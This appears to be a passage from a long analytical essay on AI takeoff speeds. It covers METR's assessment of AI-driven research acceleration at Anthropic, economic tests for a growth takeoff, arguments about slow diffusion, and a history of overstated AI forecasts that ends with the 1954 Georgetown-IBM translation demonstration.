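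Kinniment and colleagues also gave models tasks that depend on judgement. They asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is part of AI research, so the first result bears on how much of that research still needs people.

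### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

All of these trends concern released models, and AI companies use better ones internally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far by outsiders to measure progress with unreleased models included. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and conducted about 15 interviews. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores, training records, headcounts and data on how much its researchers use AI. METR's staff did not try the unreleased models themselves.

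The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it, so that unreleased models could count too. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of these finished training between July and October. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

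The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it assumed task difficulty was distributed, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The lowest estimate would mean hardly any acceleration. METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

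In the spring, after Claude Mythos Preview scored far above its predecessors, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that this might be the start of an acceleration or a single jump caused by an unusually large training run. By October the later models had stayed on the steeper line, which makes a lasting change of pace more likely than the possibility in the top row of the table. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

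METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On that guess, Anthropic without AI would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as it used to, and AI raises this to 2 times. Other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, when the acceleration began. For now, AI helps mostly as an assistant to researchers. METR's interviewees described a few early signs that models may soon contribute more on their own.

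One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagree on how much of the speed-up is due to AI, so METR's 80 percent is best treated as an informed opinion.

METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress within the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. The lack of a bottleneck that would stop progress also doesn't show that progress can accelerate further. A laboratory short of compute might keep up its new pace for years without ever exceeding it. METR still considers another acceleration a significant risk, because it didn't find strongly diminishing returns.

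### What outsiders cannot check

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR could describe what kinds of evidence were missing but not what that evidence showed, and it concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

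There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it does accept free use of their models. In May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for failing to support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. The judgement went against some of METR's own expectations, since its staff had thought diminishing returns made a marked acceleration unlikely. However, none of this lets an outsider check the 80 percent figure.

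The surveys that have attracted the most attention are the weakest part of the public evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gives these answers very little weight, because people voted with little thought and one person's gain need not speed up the whole company. It is also unclear what such a number means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one interpretation of an earlier fourfold claim, in which Anthropic would gain as much from the model as it would if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour. Poll respondents probably don't have such an exact definition in mind.

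Counts of code are firmer evidence, but they also need interpretation. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, calculates that researchers are therefore getting more than twice as much done, assuming each line is as useful and concise as before. Colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

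A slow baseline is the most serious reason to think 1.9 is too high. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors, which is easier than extending the frontier. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. The two figures would agree if Anthropic's real pace before October 2025 had been about a third faster than its scores suggest. METR acknowledges that those scores may understate the earlier pace, but offers another explanation, that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

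Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of this explanation, because hiring and experiments also cost money.

METR notes that some growth rates have risen further in recent months and that AECI has sometimes understated gains in real-world usefulness. But AECI could also overstate overall progress, because it covers tasks that a computer can grade, and models are probably improving fastest at those.

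### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's published estimates were lower than METR's. In August it said in a public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the speedup could plausibly have passed 2 already. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

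According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Its documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave an estimate of 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). These differences are small compared with the range of 1.1 to 2.9, and the published evidence does not justify treating the three figures as a rising trend.

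METR thinks Anthropic should have been more forthcoming. It found that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

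In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes from METR's results that Anthropic has already met it. That is a reasonable reading of the 80 percent and the factor of two, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, and METR compared the present with a period that may have been slow. If the proper baseline is a third faster than the one METR used, Anthropic remains well short. Under the policy, Anthropic can also cross the threshold by expecting a doubling, which is easier than having to measure one.

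Sam McCandlish, the cofounder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted many of METR's conclusions. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions and promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress and where the company stands against its policy. The analysis could settle the dispute about the baseline if it included the earlier scores, but McCandlish's defence of the redactions suggests that it will not reveal what is driving the speed-up.

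### Research tasks in daily use

Other evidence comes from the work researchers actually give to AI. In September, Naam concluded from OpenAI's records for January to July that the length of research task its models could complete reliably had stayed flat. OpenAI published longer and more detailed records in November, and Google DeepMind has released similar ones. Naam calculates from these records that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's tests and the ECI predict tasks 33 and 41 times as long. He adds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly between June and October than predicted by those extrapolations or by the *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of a fast takeoff.

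The same records show rapid improvement on longer tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed without human help rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The October agents therefore completed a larger share of four-to-eight-hour tasks than the March agents had of tasks half as long. This means the length of task that agents could complete 23 percent of the time more than doubled in seven months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have nearly quadrupled, but OpenAI's figures don't show whether it did.

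Both descriptions can be true because real tasks fail for reasons other than length. Suppose that 15 percent of requests fail because the instructions are unclear or a tool breaks. A model then reaches 80 percent overall only on tasks where it rarely makes a mistake of its own, and those tasks can remain very short even as the model gets much better at long ones. Naam allows for such failures in his 16-minute figure and says the correction barely changes his conclusions. Even so, the 80 percent horizon is a poor single measure of progress on messy work, though it is a much better measure of how often people still have to step in.

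OpenAI's gains may also have other causes. A typical researcher there spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October, up from $1,500 in September, so some of the improvement may come from more computing on each task. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of jobs writing software to serve models to users. OpenAI says that more research activity does not prove faster scientific progress.

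The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to measure contributions to research more directly. The test builds on a competition in which volunteers train a small language model as fast as possible. In about two years, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimates that each further 1 percent reduction now costs about $2,500 of human work. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. GPT-5 made no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1 and 1.5 percent faster. METR estimates that the best model was a better use of money than a person only for budgets up to about $3,300. These models are older than the ones behind Anthropic's acceleration, and the record they started from was already hard to beat. But a test like this could detect a feedback loop getting stronger, because it measures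 improvements to AI training and compares them with what people achieve for the same money.

### From a doubling to superintelligence

Cotra argues that if the pace of AI progress has doubled, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. For the total to reach four while compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, triple its earlier rate. Cotra puts the required speed-up at 2.5 to 3 times and widens this to 2 to 3 because the measurements are uncertain.

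If labour and experimental compute matter equally, doubling research output with the same compute takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so the same speed-up takes more effort today than it did originally. Cotra arrives at a factor of perhaps ten. She finds it striking that Anthropic's staff report a factor of 12 in polls, though METR gives those polls very little weight.

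Her main conclusion is that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation of the self-improvement loop leads to superintelligence within a year. She says that the labour factor could be substantially more or less than ten, and that she did not see the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz largely agrees with her about the extrapolation and adds that fast progress could still run into a bottleneck or have less effect than people expect.

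By her own formula, doubling the pace again, from four units to eight, would require software to contribute seven units, which takes 49 times the original labour. The first doubling took nine times, so the second needs more than five times as much labour, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If the staff's estimates were accurate and kept doubling every few months, AI could supply that much labour in about a year, so Cotra's scenario is not absurd. But it depends on the least reliable numbers in the assessment. It also depends on labour substituting for compute as easily at 49 times the original amount as at nine, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle with their data.

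Forecasters have reason to be cautious about both high and low estimates of AI progress. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. If METR is right, that was much too low. But METR's result is the second entry in the table's rows, and a compounding acceleration requires a third entry.

If METR repeated its measurement in October 2027 with the same precision, a pace that had stayed at double would show up as between 1.6 and 2.9 times the old rate, and a pace that had doubled again as between 3.2 and 5.9 times. Those ranges don't overlap, but a tripled pace would be hard to distinguish from either. More saturated benchmarks would widen the ranges. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested instead tracking a model's perplexity, which is its uncertainty about the next token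 of text, before the later stages of training. Perplexity doesn't saturate the way a test with a maximum score does, but measuring it at that point would miss any gains from those later stages. Companies may also slow down on purpose, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged them to in September. A lower reading in 2027 would then be poor evidence of diminishing returns, because it could reflect that decision.

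## Telling steady progress from a takeoff in the economy

METR's finding about Anthropic concerns what AI models can do. "Takeoff" can also mean a period in which the economy grows much faster than before, and many people who call AI a useful tool mean that no such period is coming. Unlike the evidence from Anthropic, most economic figures are published by governments, so AI companies can't redact them. But the figures lag behind advances in AI, because a model doesn't affect them until firms and households use it.

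### How fast the economy would have to grow

In the best-known economic test, from *Takeoff speeds* by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows about 19 percent a year, far faster than China grew during its boom. AI Impacts notes that Nick Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one of months or years, so a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense could be moderate in Bostrom's.

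World output doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so neither doubling is under way. Christiano expects the four-year doubling to come first because engineers who can build something remarkable could usually have built a slightly worse but still very useful version a little earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his opponent in that debate, thought growth might stay near 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone, in which case Christiano's test would give no warning.

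The test may give little warning even if Christiano is right. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. In the table, human output stays at 100.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI output | 1.2 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 100 | 300 |
| Total output | 101.2 | 103.7 | 111.1 | 133.3 | 200 | 400 |
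| Growth over the year before | | 2% | 7% | 20% | 50% | 100% |

Total output nearly doubles between year 0 and year 4, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. It then doubles again in a single year. Christiano would call this a slow takeoff, yet growth looks ordinary in year 1 and reaches 100 percent only four years later. The AI sector grows at the same rate throughout, and total growth speeds up only because AI makes up a growing share of output.

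Forecasters more often use a single threshold. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, set it at 30 percent growth a year, ten times the average since 1900. At that rate, the world economy would double in a little under three years. In the full version, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, he explains why he takes this figure seriously. Growth sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years, which he attributes to a feedback loop in which more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more machines that do the work of people.

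The threshold of 30 percent growth is a convention, and growth of 10 percent would already change the world a good deal. But the threshold does separate a takeoff from an ordinary boom, such as a rise in growth from 2 to 3 percent, which can be explained without a theory of machine intelligence.

### Nordhaus's tests, with newer data

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that should appear before growth takes off. If machines can replace workers easily and keep getting cheaper, firms will go on replacing workers, and owners of machines will receive a growing share of income. Eventually the number of workers no longer limits output, because machines can produce more machines, and growth speeds up. Nordhaus placed the singularity at the point where growth passes 20 percent a year. In a paper published in final form in 2021, he tested six signs on American data that mostly ended between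 2012 and 2014, and concluded that the singularity was not near.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of his six tests. The table gives its ratings as of 1 July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Rating in July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines replace labour easily | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Neutral |
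| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | Positive, but a century or more away | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Negative | Not tracked |
| Computers and software make up a rising share of capital | Positive, but over a century away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official statistics miss fast productivity growth | Negative | Not tracked |

The Lab also tracks electricity generation and interest rates. Interest rates should rise if people expect to be much richer soon. Of the Lab's 12 indicators, two count as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence, and six as neutral, including growth in output and in productivity. The Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

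Even the two strong ratings are weaker than they seem. The Lab compares each indicator's recent values with its 2010 level, not with a projection of its earlier trend, so an indicator that has kept rising at its old pace can earn the top rating. Both strong indicators fit that description, since the Lab reports that each "continues its historical upward trend". The Lab chose this method deliberately because it counts a lasting trend as evidence too. But a trend that began long before language models is weak evidence that they have changed anything.

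Nordhaus's estimates of a century or more are weak because they extend the trends of 1960 to 2012 into the future, while people who expect a singularity think those trends will break. In a discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter objected that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on strong assumptions about how technology changes an economy. The tests are good at showing that no takeoff has happened, but much worse at predicting when one might.

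Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, has sounded more excited than the lab's ratings would suggest. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports his view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms started to benefit from earlier investments in AI. Brynjolfsson calls the pattern a J-curve. Measured productivity dips before it rises, because firms first spend money on retraining and reorganising, which statisticians record as a cost but not as output. His claim and the neutral rating can both be right, because productivity growth varies so much from year to year that a doubling can stay within its normal range. In July he helped to organise Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement whose signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates, warned that AI could bring a larger transformation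 than the Industrial Revolution in much less time.

### Why a useful tool can leave growth unchanged

Growth in rich countries has stayed fairly steady through a series of inventions that people found extremely useful. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the electric motor to explain why such inventions take a long time to raise productivity. Power companies opened their first central stations in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and did not supply half until around 1920.

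In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected every machine to that shaft. Owners arranged machines by how much power they needed and often stacked them on several floors to keep the shafts short. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly replaced the engine and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then build on a single floor, put the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. This required new buildings and people who knew how to design them, and few owners would tear down a working factory. David attributed about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

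David was trying to explain a puzzle the economist Robert Solow had raised in 1987, when he joked that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s but fell back about ten years later. So even a technology that spread to nearly every office raised growth only modestly and temporarily.

Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose half of a 100-hour job gets done ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The job now takes 5 hours for the first half and 50 for the second, or 55 in all, so it speeds up only 1.8 times. Economists call the slow half a weak link. The table shows the overall speedup in other cases.

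| Share of the work that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

An enormous improvement in the machines hardly matters along the top row, but each extension of what they can do matters a great deal down the last column. A firm gets even the 1.8 only if it moves the freed workers into the slow half. Until then, it may finish no more jobs than before.

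In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) built a model of the American economy around this arithmetic. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. The gains from automation therefore come mainly from moving tasks from slowly improving workers to rapidly improving machines. Software makes up about 2 percent of American output, and in an economy of weak links even an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that computers can invert a matrix instantly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up a lot only after automation has removed the vast majority of such links.

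In their fastest scenario, progress everywhere resembles Moore's law and growth rises to 13 percent by 2040. The paper also contains far slower scenarios. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey cites a case in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, thinking automation will come much sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

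Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks. Past automation is a poor guide to that speed if one general system can learn most of these tasks. But some of them involve physical work or work that people want other people to do, and for those the economists' caution seems reasonable.

Two other effects hold growth down. As some goods get cheaper, people spend more of their income on services such as health care and teaching, so these services, where productivity rises slowly, make up more of the economy. Richer people also tend to work less. *AI anxiety*, from Faster, Please!, makes both arguments and points out that people may be much better off even if measured growth stays modest.

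### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned the historical case into a general view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, which Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they meant that people can shape AI's effects, and that these will unfold over decades. They did not mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

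"AI as Normal Technology" separates four stages. Invention produces new methods and more capable models. Innovation turns these into products. During adoption, people and firms decide to use the products. During diffusion, they reorganise their work, and governments change their rules, to get the full benefit. A hospital, for example, cannot use a model that reads patients' records until a company has built a product around it. The staff then have to learn when to trust the product, and somebody has to take responsibility for its mistakes.

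Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to be slowest where mistakes can kill people. They cite a program that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developer had reported good results, but an independent study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, with good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by 2024, but used it for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of all working hours.

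The main replies dispute the analogy with earlier technologies. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, argued that people adopt chatbots without waiting for their institutions. A doctor, for example, can ask one for advice whether or not the hospital has approved it. They also argued that a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the reorganising that slowed the adoption of earlier inventions, whereas electric motors could not help to redesign factories. People do already use chatbots without institutional approval, but asking one a question is a much smaller change than reorganising a hospital around it. The second argument depends on an AI that does not yet exist.

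Later in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the gap by writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo and others behind the scenario. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built strong artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do nearly all the mental work people do. They also agreed that such a system would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. This is a substantial concession because it makes the thesis depend on a forecast about capability, and the history of electric motors doesn't help make that forecast.

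### Adoption, output and revenue in 2026

In a regular US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms that said they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). That is quick for a new technology, but nearly four in five firms still say they don't use it. Workers report more use than firms do, but the trend varies by survey. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*, two surveys show the share of people who use generative AI at work rising towards 50 percent, while a third shows it falling.

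Wider use of AI has not reliably turned into profit. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year before. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on earnings stayed at 37 percent.

The gap between activity and output is clearest in software, where AI helps most. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). One possible explanation, based on the weak-link formula, is that coding makes up only a bit more than a third of the work in a release. In that case, writing code 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by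 30 percent if nothing else changed. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to install it. The lack of a matching rise in downloads suggests that some of the extra software was not worth much to anyone.

AI companies' revenue has risen much faster. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. In September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios) put the figure close to $70 billion. In August, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters) gave a similar figure for Anthropic at the end of July. Each figure extrapolates a full year's revenue from a recent month or so, and the two latest rest on anonymous sources. Even if they are a third too high, hardly any large business has grown so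 fast.

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI compute grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. Spending rose about 2.4-fold a year and output about 21-fold, so the price of a given amount of AI work fell by nearly nine-tenths each year. National accounts weight each product by what people spend on it, and spending on AI is still small, which helps explain how the industry can grow this fast without noticeably changing the economy's growth rate.

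The latest reported revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic total about $135 billion a year, roughly a tenth of 1 percent of world output. OpenAI's revenue has been more than tripling each year. If the whole industry kept tripling, in about two years it would reach the starting point of the table in which AI output triples, and economic growth would still look ordinary for another year or two after that. Revenue is only a crude stand-in for output, and extending such a trend is the mistake that the population forecasters made in 1960. But the calculation shows why unchanged economic growth in 2026 is weak evidence against a takeoff, since most takeoffs would also begin with ordinary growth.

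The economist Robin Hanson thinks the trend has already broken. In Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, he writes that AI firms' revenue has plateaued far below what their spending requires. He gives no figures, and the reports up to September show the opposite, so a plateau would have to be very recent. He also notes that programmers' total wages have not risen noticeably, though he would expect them to if AI made programmers much more productive. But if customers don't want a lot more software once it gets cheaper, more productive programmers can earn less in total. Hanson's better argument is that the world buys little mathematics, and that skill at mathematics and coding may not carry over to most other jobs.

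### Slow diffusion and fast laboratories

In Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby says he thinks the AI frontier is moving extremely fast but companies will need a long time to reorganise around it. Others who stress slow diffusion sometimes conclude that AI itself will advance slowly.

The conclusion does not follow, because a laboratory that wants AI to speed up its research has to change only its own habits. It employs a few thousand people who know the technology better than anyone, its work is largely code, and no regulator has to approve each new tool. A laboratory could keep improving its models even if all the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in hospitals remained. The measured acceleration at Anthropic came in a year when most American firms told the Census Bureau that they did not use AI. Laboratories have weak links too, such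 as compute for experiments, but these differ from the ones in hospitals.

Diffusion affects the laboratories through funding, because if firms stopped finding uses for AI, investors would eventually stop paying for new chips. Hanson expects that fear of a crash could lead to big cuts in AI development. Slow diffusion may also limit how models can be trained. A model can train on proofs inside a data centre, but to become good at running a business it may need to observe many businesses, which would have to give it access. This second limit applies mostly to general ability. It would do little to stop a model from getting better at AI research, because the laboratory can provide that training itself.

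Slow diffusion also does not protect people from harm. Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link can disable the whole chain. Attacks do not require the target's cooperation, as when agents broke into Hugging Face. An attacker with a model that is superhuman at programming could damage the financial system before any bank adopts AI.

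The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, counts Narayanan among the responsible sceptics, who accept that AI capabilities are improving rapidly but doubt a sudden transformation. Williams largely shares their view, though he argues that even their best arguments concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction. They suggest that change will be more gradual and uneven than enthusiasts expect.

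Noah Smith goes further and asks whether the dispute over an intelligence explosion matters. In July, he wrote on his site Noahpinion that people still lived basically the same lives despite very capable AI, and that productivity growth was decent but nothing amazing. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, from November, argues that steady progress will make AI superhuman in most fields within fairly few years anyway. Models went from failing at simple addition to solving famous mathematical problems in about three years, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. If an explosion is possible, Smith adds, slowing AI progress by half would only delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037.

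Smith also doubts that output will rise smoothly as models improve. Firms usually adopt a technology once it is good enough to pay for itself, and their productivity then rises quickly for a while and levels off. He cites studies that found this pattern with electrification and computer-controlled machines, and calls these episodes "little local Singularities". A model that handles 90 percent of insurance claims correctly may be useless to an insurer that needs 99 percent, and a small improvement could then change the insurer's whole business. If many industries reached their thresholds at about the same time, steady progress in capability could produce years of unremarkable growth followed by a burst. An economist might mistake that burst for runaway progress in AI itself.

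Smith is right that denying a takeoff gives little reason to expect a quiet future. But he dismisses the difference in speed too easily when he treats a delay of two to five years as a chance to try some new restaurants. Factory owners took about four decades to learn how to use electric motors. People who write safety rules, retrain workers or test new models would have to do much of their learning in those few years, and would have half as long if the pace doubled.

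## Seventy years of overstated AI promises and how they arose

An obvious objection to forecasts that AI will change the economy within a few years is that AI researchers and companies have promised changes of that size since the 1950s and have usually missed their dates. Many of the failures followed a similar course. Researchers got a striking result on a small problem. They or their admirers assumed that the general problem was just a larger version of it, and named a date for solving it. Newspapers and funding bodies spread the forecast. The method then failed on larger problems, a critical review or a loss of customers made the failure public, and sponsors cut the money. A long period of such cuts is called an AI winter. Some useful part of the work usually survived, often under another name.

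The most important mistake, made at the second stage, is what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus came to call the first-step fallacy, an idea he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Someone who climbs a hill gets closer to the sky, but that is no evidence that more climbing will reach it. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, quotes Bar-Hillel's account of how the mistake arose in machine translation. Researchers solved a great many problems in the first year and felt that a working system was close, but they had solved the simplest problems, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

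Suppose a task consists of 100 problems and a team solves 80 of them in a year. Someone who assumes the same pace will expect the other 20 to take three months. If each of those 20 takes six months, the team needs another ten years. The early success did not show how hard the remaining problems were.

### Russian into English, 1954

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a translation program in New York. An operator who knew no Russian punched more than sixty Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed each one in English within seconds. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), explains one of the rules. Russian puts the words for "major general" in the opposite order, *gyeneral mayor*. The programmers attached the number 21 to *gyeneral* and 110 to *mayor*. When the computer reached a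 word with the number 110, it looked back for a 21 and, if it found one, printed the two words in reverse order.

The linguists had fitted the dictionary to the sentences. According to IBM, they wrote the sentences first, then worked out which numbers to attach to the words to produce the right English. Hutchins (2004) notes in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that the dictionary gave only two of the many English translations of the preposition *k*. Most of the sentences varied a few patterns from chemistry, such as making starch from potatoes or getting iron from ore. Reporters mostly quoted the roughly 20 sentences that were more varied.

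Léon Dostert, the linguist who started the project, predicted that in "five, perhaps three years" computers might be translating important kinds of text in several languages. He estimated that scientific and technical literature in general might take as many as a hundred rules. In the *New York Times* article *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) gave the size of the vocabulary and added that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the machine could store. Its memory could hold about a million short words, he reported, and Webster's largest dictionary had 600,000 entries. This is a clear example of the first-step fallacy. Storing words was much easier than choosing among their meanings, and a larger dictionary makes that choice harder because it contains more meanings.

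The press reported the machine's limits. Ubell (1954), in the *New York Herald Tribune*, included Dostert's warning that its small vocabulary and limited grammar restricted it, and then gave Dostert's forecast of three to five years. IBM called the demonstration only "a scientific sample". But the forecast was repeated more widely than the warnings. *Georgetown-IBM experiment*, a collection of press reports, includes a headline from Toronto's *Globe and Mail*, "Electronic translations possible in five years".

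American government agencies spent $19.8 million on machine-translation research over the next decade or so, according to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966). ALPAC was a committee that advised three of the funding agencies. In the report's chapter "The Present State of Machine Translation", the committee wrote that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". After eight years of work, the Georgetown team had needed people to correct its output, and translating this way took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation. In a test with physics texts, people who read uncorrected output worked 21 percent more slowly and scored 29 percent lower on comprehension than people who read human translations.

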